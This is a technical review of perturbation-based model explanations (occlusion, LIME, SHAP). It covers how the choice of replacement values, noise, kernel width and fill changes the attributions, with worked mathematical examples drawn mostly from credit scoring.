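# How the Choice of Perturbations Changes Perturbation-Based Explanations

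## How perturbation-based explanations are made

A perturbation-based explanation identifies which parts of an input affected one output of a machine-learning model. Someone alters parts of the input, queries the model again and checks whether the output changes. For example, a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will default. One applicant uses 85 percent of the available credit limit and has a recent late payment. The model estimates 0.40, and the bank declines the application. The applicant asks how much the heavy use of credit counted. Most models need a value in every field, so the bank cannot simply leave out credit use and compare the new prediction with 0.40. Covert, Lundberg and Lee point out this difficulty in *Explaining by Removing* (2020).

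When utilisation, the share of the limit in use, is removed from a loan application, something has to fill the empty field. Each altered copy of the application is a perturbation, and the number credited to a feature is its attribution. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model's original estimate is 0.40 and that replacing utilisation with zero lowers it to 0.22. Utilisation then has an attribution of 0.18. If the bank instead copies in the utilisation of past applicants, one after another, and averages the model's outputs, the result might be 0.30 and the attribution 0.10. If it copies only from past applicants who also paid late, and who tend to run higher balances, the average might be 0.36 and the attribution 0.04. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, take a bank's loan decisions as one of their cases. They distinguish an interventional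 reading of absence, which cuts the tie between the absent feature and the rest of the record, from an observational reading, which keeps it, and they hold that the right choice depends on how the explanation will be applied.

The best-known methods, occlusion (2013), LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), remain in use. *XAI-Arena* (2026) lists SHAP and LIME among the methods commonly used in practice, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review for clinical researchers, still recommends LIME for a quick explanation of one patient's prediction. Image researchers still cover regions and query the model again, though *Inpainting Insights* (2026) fills the regions with photorealistic content instead of the grey used in earlier work.

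### Occlusion

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know whether an image classifier located the object in a picture or relied on its surroundings. They covered part of the picture with a grey square and recorded the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the square as moving "with a fixed step width" from left to right and top to bottom. The recorded changes in probability form a heat map. In a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face. When the face was hidden and a ball was still visible, the classifier's top label became "tennis ball".

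The attribution of a region is the model's output on the intact picture minus its output with that region covered. This takes one query per region and involves no randomness, but it can miss redundant evidence. If two entries in a credit file report the same missed payment, and the model reacts to either, removing one changes nothing, so both receive an attribution of zero. LIME and SHAP avoid this by altering several parts at once.

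### LIME

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, begin by splitting the input into parts that a person can recognise: the words of a text, or the superpixels of an image, which are patches of similar adjoining pixels. The program then makes perturbations by keeping a random selection of the parts and removing the rest. In the original version it draws at random how many parts to keep, and then which ones. It queries the model on every perturbation and gives each result a weight that falls with distance from the original input. Finally it fits a simple model, the surrogate, to the weighted results, and the surrogate's coefficients serve as the attributions. In symbols:

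$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z,z'\in\mathcal{Z}}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$x$ is the input, $f$ is the model to explain, and $G$ is the set of candidate surrogates, of which $g$ is one. $\mathcal{Z}$ is the collection of perturbations. Each perturbation has two forms, a complete input $z$ that $f$ can process and a string of ones and zeros $z'$ that records which parts of $x$ were kept. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ depends on the distance $D(x,z)$ and on the kernel width $\sigma$, which sets how fast the weight falls with distance. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complicated surrogates, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to infinity when $g$ uses more than $K$ parts. The explanation $\xi(x)$ is the surrogate that minimizes the whole expression. Finding it exactly is impractical, so they select $K$ parts with the Lasso,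 a regression technique that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares.

LIME can reveal problems that a classifier's accuracy doesn't show. In the paper that introduced LIME, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out texts. But LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject.

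The name LIME does not identify the perturbations behind an explanation, because the objective does not specify what happens to a removed part. Ribeiro and colleagues grey out superpixels, whereas Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe the same method as filling them with an average of neighbouring pixels. In the documentation of the LIME package for Python, the entry for the fill colour reads "TODO". For numerical columns in tables, the same documentation describes draws from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the training data. When the Python package sorts numbers into bins, which is its default, it picks a different bin from the applicant's and draws a value inside it, according to Covert and colleagues. The package for R offers bins, a normal distribution or a smoothed estimate of the column's actual distribution, according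 to Gruber's *LIME and Sampling*.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee took their starting point from game theory. The Shapley value divides a joint gain among players according to what each adds when joining the others. In SHAP the players are features, and a coalition is a set of features that count as present. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,\bigl(|F|-|S|-1\bigr)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

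$F$ is the set of all features, and $S$ runs over the coalitions that leave out $i$. Vertical bars count the members of a set, and $n!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. The value $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values and the others are absent. The bracket is the change in that average when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders of adding the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

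For example, suppose a model has two features, and its average output is 0.10 with both absent, 0.16 with only utilisation present, 0.30 with only the late payment and 0.40 with both. Utilisation raises the output by 0.06 if it is added first and by 0.10 if it is added second, so its attribution is the average, 0.08. The late payment raises it by 0.20 or 0.24, so its attribution is 0.22. The two attributions add up to 0.30, the difference between the average output and the applicant's output. LIME's coefficients are not guaranteed to add up to this difference.

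The formula does not specify how to compute $v(S)$, so the problem of the applicant's empty field arises again. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the values of the present features. Because this is hard to compute, they offer a shortcut that treats the features as independent and takes the absent values from other records, called the background data, regardless of the present values. According to the SHAP software's documentation, the user can supply the whole training set, a summary of it or a single reference record as the background. If the background consists of zeros, absent features are set to zero.

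The number of coalitions doubles with each feature and passes one billion at thirty features. KernelSHAP, the version that works with any model, therefore evaluates only a sample of them. It fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does, but uses weights that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the coefficients are Shapley values. Coalitions with almost no features or almost all of them get the highest weights. By default, the software evaluates 2,048 samples plus two per feature, or 2,108 for a table with thirty columns.

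### The parts of a perturbation scheme

A perturbation scheme is the full rule for making perturbations, and it contains at least five decisions.

One choice is the unit to perturb, which may be a pixel or a superpixel, a word or a sentence, a single field or several together. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, replace balance, limit and utilisation as one block. Utilisation is the ratio of balance to limit, so changing one of the three alone would produce a record that no applicant could have.

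The most visible decision is what to replace a removed feature with. Most models treat a zero in the income field as meaning that the applicant earns nothing, unless someone trained them with missing values marked as zero. Some replacements remove less than they appear to. Covert and colleagues observe that blurring an image leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains in place, and that LIME's replacement values for tabular data still depend on the value they are supposed to remove.

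The size of a grey square, the scale of the noise and the width of LIME's kernel each control how much an explanation depends on inputs far from the original. For tables, LIME's Python package sets the default kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, so a table with sixteen columns gets a width of 3, whatever the columns contain. By default, the package also centres the normal distribution it samples from on the average of the training data, which may be far from the applicant.

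Gruber notes that both LIME packages sample each column separately and so lose all correlation between columns. A perturbation can then combine an age of 20 with thirty years of employment, which is unlike anything in the model's training data. Preserving the correlations can change which features receive credit, but it requires estimating how the absent features vary given the present ones. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists this extra modelling as a disadvantage compared with the version that ignores dependence between features.

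The last decision is how many samples to use, which depends partly on computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest's prediction with 5,000 samples, but about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network.

A scheme is hand-set if a person fixes the change, and data-driven if the replacements come from observed data or from a model fitted to data. The difference is one of degree, and the table lists schemes roughly from the most hand-set to the most data-driven.

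| Scheme | What fills the gap | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Grey square or superpixel | One fixed colour | Colour, shape and size of the region |
| Edited sentence | Words that a person writes | The concept to change, and the wording |
| Fixed noise | The original value plus a random number | Scale and shape of the noise |
| Column-by-column sampling | A draw from a distribution fitted to one column | Type of distribution, number of bins |
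| Background data | Values from recorded cases | Which records to include |
| Resampled neighbours | Values from complete records similar to the case | How many neighbours, and what counts as similar |
| Conditional model | A draw that suits the features still present | Type of model, and the data to fit it on |
| Generated fill | Image content from a generative model | Which generator |

Every perturbation scheme leaves some choices to the person using it. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, builds perturbations from complete training records, which is about as data-driven as a scheme for tabular data can be. But Burger also chose a measure of nearness, a pool of the 150 nearest records and a sample size of 1,500. Chen and colleagues list four ways to model the absent features: a normal distribution, a copula (a device for joining separate distributions), an empirical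 estimate and a neural network. Someone has to choose among these too, and the data rarely determine which to use.

### Sampling noise and the target quantity

An explainer with a random step returns an estimate. As the number of samples grows, the estimate converges to a fixed value, called the scheme's target quantity. Sampling noise is the variation between runs of the same scheme with different random draws. Two explanations of the same prediction can therefore differ because of sampling noise or because their schemes have different target quantities. Taking more samples reduces the noise but doesn't change the target quantities.

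Gruber demonstrates the noise on a model whose output rises and falls like a sine wave. Two LIME runs with identical settings but different random seeds produced completely different surrogates. A larger sample made the difference negligible. A wider kernel also brought the runs closer together, but it did so by giving distant perturbations more weight, so the surrogate no longer described the model near the chosen point.

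Occlusion with a grey square involves no randomness, so every repetition gives the same heat map, but using a black square instead may give a different one.

For the loan applicant, changing the target can matter more than changing the noise. Sudjianto and Burakov simulate a declined applicant with a recent serious delinquency and a utilisation of 53 percent. Delinquency contributes most to the gap in scores between this applicant and a broad sample of applicants who only just passed. Revolving credit contributes most when the comparison is with passing applicants who have more similar delinquency histories and an average utilisation of 27 percent, even though the applicant's record and the model are the same. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the official guidance on Regulation B, a US credit rule, allows a lender to choose its reasons for declining an applicant by comparison with people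 who scored at or just above the cutoff, or with everyone who applied.

The number of samples is the only one of the five decisions in a scheme that doesn't change the target quantity. But whether a particular change alters the target quantity or only produces sampling noise depends on what the user holds fixed. Suppose an analyst draws 100 background records at random from a file of 100,000. Exchanging them for another 100 changes the target quantity if the scheme specifies those exact records. If the scheme specifies only that 100 records are drawn at random from the file, the exchange produces sampling noise, which a larger draw would reduce. Readers can't tell which case applies if the explanation doesn't include the rule for choosing records.

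### Fidelity and stability

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate or explanation matches the explained model on a stated set of inputs. Stability is how little the explanation changes when someone repeats the procedure or alters it slightly. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) treats the distinction as established, and an explanation can have one property without the other. A surrogate with the same coefficients for every applicant would be perfectly stable but mostly wrong. Conversely, if balance and utilisation rise and fall together in the perturbations, weight can shift between them from run to run while the surrogate's predictions hardly change.

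The "stated set of inputs" matters as much as the score. Burger measures fidelity by the average squared difference between surrogate and model over an evaluation distribution, which may differ from the distribution of perturbations used to fit the surrogate. Regions with many evaluation inputs dominate that average, so a surrogate can match the model closely across a wide neighbourhood but poorly in the small region around the applicant, the region the applicant asked about. Fidelity also doesn't measure accuracy about the world, because a faithful surrogate of a bad credit model reproduces that model's mistakes.

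## Mathematical results on what the explainer estimates

Calculations on models with one or two inputs are enough to prove that the quantity the explainer estimates depends on the perturbation scheme. The coefficients of a linear surrogate change with the size and correlation of the perturbations. Shapley values change with the rule for filling in absent features, and researchers have argued since 2019 about which rule is right.

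### The slope of a linear surrogate

Suppose an explainer makes each perturbation by adding random noise $u$ to the input $x$. The noise follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The explainer gives every perturbation the same weight and fits a linear surrogate with intercept $b_0$ and coefficients $b$. With unlimited samples it minimizes

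$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x+u)-b_0-b^\top u)^2\bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the noise. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero. Since the noise averages to zero, the intercept drops out of that condition, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[u\,f(x+u)]=\Sigma\,b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[u\,f(x+u)].$$

The next step uses a property of the normal curve. In one dimension, with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the density $p$ satisfies $u\,p(u)=-\sigma^2p'(u)$. Substituting this and integrating by parts gives

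$$\mathbb{E}[u\,f(x+u)]=-\sigma^2\!\int f(x+u)\,p'(u)\,du=\sigma^2\!\int f'(x+u)\,p(u)\,du=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[f'(x+u)].$$

Statisticians call this Stein's lemma. With several features, $\Sigma$ takes the place of $\sigma^2$ and cancels against $\Sigma^{-1}$, so

$$b=\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+u)].$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ contains the model's slope in each feature. The surrogate's coefficients are therefore the model's slopes averaged over all the perturbations, and these averages may differ from the slopes at the input.

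*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves this for any invertible covariance matrix. Its surrogate is LIME without bins, weights or a complexity penalty. It estimates the same quantity as SmoothGrad, which averages a neural network's gradient over many noisy copies of an input. The match with the average gradient requires a model without jumps. A decision tree's output is constant except at jumps, so its average gradient is zero, but the formula $b=\Sigma^{-1}\mathbb{E}[u\,f(x+u)]$ still holds.

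Take $f(x)=x^3$ at $x=1$. The slope at any point $a$ is $3a^2$, so it is 3 at the input itself. The surrogate's coefficient is

$$\mathbb{E}[3(1+u)^2]=3\bigl(1+2\,\mathbb{E}[u]+\mathbb{E}[u^2]\bigr)=3+3\sigma^2.$$

Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ gives 3.03, and noise with $\sigma=1$ gives 6. Both values are exact, so more samples would not remove the difference. The first describes the curve very near 1. The second is the slope of the best straight line through the curve from roughly −1 to 3, where most of the wider perturbations fall.

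Correlation in the noise can also change which feature comes first. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2^2$, and explain it at $(0,0)$ with noise of variance 1 in each feature and correlation $\rho$ between them. The gradient is $(x_2^2,\;2x_1x_2)$. The average of $x_2^2$ is the variance, 1, and the average of $x_1x_2$ is the correlation, $\rho$, so the coefficients are

$$b=(1,\;2\rho).$$

With independent noise, $\rho=0$ and the coefficients are $(1, 0)$, so the second feature appears irrelevant. At $\rho=0.9$ they are $(1, 1.8)$ and the second feature ranks first. The order switches at $\rho=0.5$. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ in both features, the coefficients are $(s^2,\;2\rho s^2)$, so reducing the noise shrinks both without changing their order. The model's actual gradient at $(0,0)$ is zero in both features.

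An advantage of wide noise is that the explanation varies more smoothly from one applicant to the next. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the explanations of two nearby inputs can differ by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ times the distance between the inputs, where $G$ is the largest size of the model's gradient and $\sigma$ is the width of the noise. Doubling $\sigma$ halves this limit, but the coefficients then average over a larger region.

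### Bins and weights in LIME

LIME's default version for tables works differently. It sorts each column into four bins and records only whether each perturbation falls in the same bin as the input. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what this estimates when the model is linear and the perturbations follow a normal distribution with independent features. Their formula for the coefficient of feature $j$ is equivalent to

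$$\beta_j=a_j\,\bigl(m_j^{\text{in}}-m_j^{\text{out}}\bigr),$$

where $a_j$ is the model's slope in that feature. The two $m$ terms are weighted averages of the feature's value, one over perturbations inside the input's bin and the other over perturbations outside it.

A feature that the model ignores has a slope of zero and correctly gets a coefficient of zero. But the difference in the bracket depends on the bin and the kernel width, and it can distort the comparison between features. Garreau and von Luxburg tested the model $10x_1-10x_2$, which is equally sensitive to both features. With a kernel width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero but the first was not. A narrower kernel gives more weight to perturbations near the input. At one width, the weighted averages inside and outside the bin are equal, so LIME gives a coefficient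 of zero to a feature that affects the prediction.

The same analysis shows a limit on fidelity. The surrogate's prediction at the input generally differs from the model's, and taking more samples doesn't eliminate the difference.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) extended the analysis to the default software, with arbitrary bins and some nonlinear models. In the large-sample limit, the explanation depends only on which bins the input falls into. Two applicants in the same bins therefore get identical explanations, however different their predictions, and a tiny change that moves an applicant across a bin boundary can produce a completely different explanation. Features the model doesn't use still get zero, apart from sampling noise, and some kernel widths still cancel a coefficient. Explanations of models that split the inputs into boxes, such as decision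 trees, can also contain artifacts that could mislead a reader.

Similar results exist for text and images. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), Mardaoui and Garreau derive the limiting coefficients for text and find the explanations meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. In *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), Garreau and Mardaoui show that the coefficients for smooth models resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. Integrated gradients average the model's slope along a straight line from a reference image to the input, so these coefficients also reflect the model's behavior at some distance from the original image.

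LIME's weights also affect how quickly it approaches its target quantity. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) consider an image with 20 superpixels, each of which LIME keeps or removes with equal probability. A perturbation with $k$ superpixels removed gets the weight $e^{-k/w^2}$, where $w$ is the kernel width, 0.25 by default for images. The weight is about $10^{-7}$ when one superpixel is removed and about $10^{-70}$ when ten are removed, which is the typical number. Only about two samples in 100,000 have one superpixel removed or none, so nearly all the samples have almost no effect on the fit. The penalty on large coefficients then dominates the fit and pushes the attributions towards zero.

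Tan and colleagues avoid this by moving the weights into the sampler. Write $P(z')$ for the probability of drawing the pattern $z'$ of kept and removed superpixels, $\pi(z')$ for its weight and $\ell(z')$ for the surrogate's squared error on it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\pi(z')\,\ell(z')]=Z\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}[\ell(z')],\qquad \tilde P(z')=\frac{\pi(z')P(z')}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the average weight under $P$. Drawing from $\tilde P$ and weighting every sample equally therefore leads to the same surrogate, provided that the penalty is rescaled by $Z$. For LIME, $\tilde P$ keeps each superpixel independently with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/w^2})$. At $w=1$ that is 73 percent, so a typical perturbation of the 20-superpixel image loses about five. The target quantity stays the same and only the speed of convergence changes.

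The proved difference in speed is large. To bring the error below $\epsilon$ with failure probability $\delta$, it is enough for the number of samples to grow in proportion to

$$\epsilon^{-2}\,d^{9}\,2^{8d}\,e^{8/w^2}\log(4d/\delta)\;\text{ for LIME},\qquad \epsilon^{-2}\,d^{5}\,e^{4/w^2}\log(4d/\delta)\;\text{ for the new sampler},$$

where $d$ is the number of superpixels. Both expressions are sufficient sample sizes, so they don't prove that LIME actually needs so many. And fast convergence is not always useful. At the default width of 0.25, the new sampler would remove a given superpixel about once in nine million draws. A run of 2,048 samples on 20 superpixels would almost always consist of 2,048 copies of the intact image, which would make the result very stable and tell the user nothing about which superpixels matter.

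Another version in *GLIME* does change the target quantity. It adds normally distributed noise to the input, whereas LIME replaces superpixels with a reference such as black or an average colour. LIME's explanation varies with that reference because all its perturbations lie between the input and the reference. Noise centred on the input requires no reference, but the user still has to choose its scale.

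### Two Shapley values for one prediction

Shapley values depend on how a feature's absence is interpreted. The interventional interpretation leads to an independent fill (also called marginal or off-manifold), which ignores the features still present. The observational interpretation leads to a conditional fill (also called on-manifold), which takes them into account. An independent fill can still preserve correlations among the absent features. For example, if balance and utilisation are both absent, the explainer can copy both values from the same record.

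Let the model be $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, which does not use $x_2$. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The input to explain is $(1,1)$. The table gives the average output $v(S)$ for each set $S$ of present features.

| Present features | Independent fill | Conditional fill |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | $\rho$ |
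| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. When $x_2=1$ is present and $x_1$ is absent, independent draws of $x_1$ average 0, while conditional draws average $\rho$ because $\mathbb{E}[X_1\mid X_2=1]=\rho$ for these distributions.

The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two possible orders. Under the independent fill,

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(1-0)\bigr]=1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(0-0)+(1-1)\bigr]=0.$$

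Under the conditional fill,

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(1-\rho)\bigr]=1-\tfrac{\rho}{2},\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(\rho-0)+(1-1)\bigr]=\tfrac{\rho}{2}.$$

At $\rho=0.9$ the attributions are 0.55 and 0.45, so nearly half the credit goes to a feature the model does not use. Both pairs add up to 1, as Shapley values must here, so one cannot tell from the sum which fill produced a given pair.

The conditional fill also moves credit between features that the model does use. Chen and colleagues take $f=x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$, with standard normal features. The independent fill gives $(1,2,3)$, the model's coefficients. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$ and $x_1$ is independent of both, the same calculation as above gives $(1,\;2+\rho/2,\;3-\rho/2)$ for the conditional fill. At $\rho=0.9$, the second and third features receive almost equal credit, 2.45 and 2.55.

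### The dispute over the fill

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional fill and used the independent fill as a shortcut. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the independent fill is the right definition. They distinguish an applicant's true features from the numbers entered into the program. An applicant's income and credit use may have common causes, but the entered numbers alone determine the program's output. To find out what one entry does, an analyst should set it by hand and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, which causality theory calls an intervention. Averaging the output under such interventions gives exactly the independent fill and requires no theory of how income and credit use affect each other.

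Janzing and colleagues give the example of the model $f=x_1$ with two binary features that are always equal. For an input of ones, the conditional fill gives each feature 1/4, so $x_2$ gets half the credit even though the model does not use it. They also tested linear models, where the conditional fill had larger errors than the independent fill. These tests are weaker evidence than their argument because they assume the correct answer is slope times distance from the mean, which is what the independent fill produces for a linear model.

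Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead take Shapley values under the conditional distribution as the true ones. They warn that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations", even for a simple linear model, and therefore extended KernelSHAP to dependent features. Janzing and colleagues reply that this improves the approximation to the wrong quantity. Because the two groups define an accurate Shapley value differently, a smaller error on either group's measure doesn't show which definition is right.

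Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that the independent fill, which combines one record's present features with another's absent ones, can create off-distribution inputs, where training has not constrained the model's output. They built an artificial outlier-detection task with 20 features that normally all agree. In the outliers, the first five features disagree with the other fifteen, so those five should get the largest attributions. The detector classified every case correctly, but explanations with the independent fill failed to rank the five features highest in a quarter of cases when the data had minimal noise, and in two-thirds when it had the most. This happened partly because mixing records created new outliers, which the detector flagged. The conditional fill produced far fewer errors.

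Supporters of the independent fill can correctly answer that the model accepts these mixed records and that its output on them is a fact about the model. But that output may have no bearing on any case in which the model will be used.

Frye and colleagues also show how the independent fill can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature. If the other features determine sex almost exactly, a developer can replace the sex field with a formula based on them. Predictions on real people barely change, but the attribution for sex drops to zero. They trained a neural network to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5 percent of the data. Averaged over the data, the independent fill gave sex an attribution of zero in the altered version, whereas the conditional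 fill gave similar attributions for both versions.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the reverse case, in which a fairness rule forbids a model to use some feature and the model does not use it. The conditional fill may still give that feature a large attribution, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model breaks the rule. The same property that lets Frye and colleagues detect a hidden proxy causes this error. In a linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features had no influence on the output, yet all seven received credit. A conditional attribution for sex shows that the output is associated with sex, but not whether the model uses the sex field, a proxy for it, or a legitimate feature that happens to be correlated with it.

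Chen and colleagues, who hold that the two fills suit different questions, tested both on two problems. In their loan example, they ranked each applicant's features by attribution, replaced the top features with their average values one at a time, and recorded the predicted odds of default. The odds fell much faster with the ranking from the independent fill. This is close to guaranteed for a linear model, because that ranking orders features by how much the replacement will change the output. In their biological example, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional fill recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave some of the credit to genes the Lasso had dropped. The independent fill also improved when they replaced the Lasso with a model that spreads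 its weights over correlated genes, so a researcher can get some of the same benefit by changing the model.

Matching the fill to the question works well when the question is clear. An applicant who wants to know which entries moved the score needs the independent fill, and a biologist looking for genes to test may prefer the conditional fill. This approach is less helpful to a regulator who asks whether a lender discriminates, because that question concerns both the program and the people it scores.

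*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, using causal knowledge to decide which absent features should change when a feature is set, since a change in one feature can cause changes in others. It then divides each attribution into a direct effect on the prediction and an indirect effect through other features. The user must know or assume at least part of the causal structure, a requirement that Janzing and colleagues had deliberately avoided.

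Under the conditional fill, the attributions also depend on the method used to estimate the conditional distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the simplest method, which averages the model's output over the training records that match the input on the present features. If every value of the input is unique in the data, as is common with continuous measurements, the only match is the input itself. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, and after averaging over orders every feature gets the same attribution, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data causes this. Treating nearby values as matches avoids it, but the attributions then depend on the definition of "nearby".

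Developers often justify SHAP by a theorem that the Shapley value is the only way to divide credit that satisfies certain fairness rules. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that this theorem, like the formula, leaves the definition of $v(S)$ open. They list methods that retrain the model on each set of features, average over conditional or independent draws, or copy absent values from one reference record, and each yields a different Shapley value. They prefer the single reference record, for which they prove a uniqueness result in terms of the model itself.

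Their preferred version moves the decision to the reference record. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that Shapley values under the independent fill are an average of single-reference values:

$$\phi_i(f,x,D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{b\in D}\phi_i(f,x,b),$$

where $D$ is the background data and $b$ is one of its records. The formula warns against replacing the background with its average record, which is safe only for linear models. Take a single feature with $f(x)=x^2$, an input of 1, and background records of −1 and 1. Compared with either record, the output doesn't change, so the attribution is 0. Compared with their average, which is 0, the output rises by 1, and so does the attribution.

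*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as "a source of controversy". It lists Aas and colleagues as supporters of the independent fill, although they set out to replace that assumption.

### Limits on how far an explanation can move

Some results limit how much an explanation can change while the scheme stays the same. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, study methods that remove features and summarize the effect, including occlusion and SHAP. They assume that the model's output never changes faster than $L$ per unit of distance between inputs, and that it never exceeds $B$ in size. For Shapley values and occlusion, two inputs $x$ and $x'$ then have attributions that satisfy

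$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f,x')\|_2\le 2\sqrt{d}\,\bigl(L+2BM\bigr)\,\|x-x'\|_2,$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The constant $M$ limits how fast the distribution of the absent features changes as the present ones change. The term $2BM$ applies only to the conditional fill. With a fixed reference or an independent fill, the factor is just $L$.

For two standard normal features with correlation 0.9, a formula by Lin and colleagues gives $M\approx1.54$. If the output is a probability, $B=1$, and the conditional fill adds about 3.1 to $L$. If the features are independent, $M$ is zero and the conditional fill adds nothing to $L$. Strong correlation therefore weakens the guarantee for the conditional fill, because a slight change in an applicant's balance can substantially shift the range of plausible values for utilisation.

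When the model changes and the input stays the same, the conditional fill has the stronger guarantee. For models $f$ and $f'$,

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\|_2\le 2\sqrt{d}\,\max|f-f'|.$$

For the conditional fill, the maximum runs only over inputs that can occur in the data, while for the other fills it runs over every input, including those that cannot occur. This explains the census result of Frye and colleagues. Two models that agree on all realistic records must receive the same conditional attributions, but their independent attributions can differ as much as their outputs differ on unrealistic records.

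These bounds are upper limits, and actual changes may be much smaller. They assume that the average outputs are calculated exactly, and the limit on $L$ excludes models whose outputs jump, such as decision trees. Lin and colleagues found that training neural networks with weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights, made Shapley attributions less sensitive to small changes in the input, as the first bound predicts. Neither bound limits how much the explanation can change from one fill to another.

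### Regional explanations

With independent features the two fills coincide, so the dispute over them disappears. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, show that a problem remains even then, and even with exact computation. They consider a model that switches between two formulas:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}a_1x_1+a_2x_2 & \text{if } x_6\le 0,\\ a_3x_3+a_4x_4 & \text{if } x_6>0.\end{cases}$$

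For an input with $x_6\le0$, small changes in $x_3$ have no effect on the output. Its Shapley value is nevertheless

$$\phi_3=\tfrac12\,P(X_6>0)\;a_3\,\bigl(x_3-\mathbb{E}[X_3]\bigr).$$

In half of all orders, $x_3$ comes before $x_6$. The explainer then draws values of $x_6$ from the data, and some of them switch the model to the other formula, which uses $x_3$. If $x_6$ is positive half the time, $a_3=1$, and $x_3$ is one unit above its mean, then the attribution of $x_3$ is 0.25. LIME has the same problem with this model. Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version of the Shapley result for models made of linear pieces, which include many neural networks.

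How serious this is depends on what "local" should mean. A feature that the model never uses still gets zero when the features are independent, so the objection concerns features that the model uses for other applicants. A defender of Shapley values could say that they compare this applicant with the whole population, some of which falls under the other formula. But an applicant who wants to know what would change the decision could waste effort changing $x_3$.

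Amoukou and Brunel propose R-LOCO, a method that avoids filling in features. It trains one model with all the features and another without each feature in turn, then records how much each omission worsens the prediction for every case. It groups cases with similar effects into regions and gives each new case the average effects for its region. Retraining removes the need for impossible inputs, but the method then measures how useful a feature is for predicting the real outcome. The bank's original model might rely on a feature that a retrained model could easily do without. The regions also depend on the user's choice of accuracy measure, clustering method and similarity measure.

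### Where the theory stops

The examples prove that the scheme can change the answer, by a factor of two for $x^3$ and by a change of ranking for $x_1x_2^2$, but they don't show how often this happens with trained models. If a model is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, so the surrogate under normal noise has the same coefficients at any scale and correlation. If the features are independent, the conditional and independent fills give identical Shapley values. Real models and data lie somewhere between these cases and the worst ones, depending on how strongly the model curves around a given input and how closely its features are related. The formulas take these properties as inputs, so finding the size of the effect requires changing one part of the scheme on a trained model, holding the rest fixed, and taking enough samples to separate the change from sampling noise.

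## Experiments that repeat the same explanation

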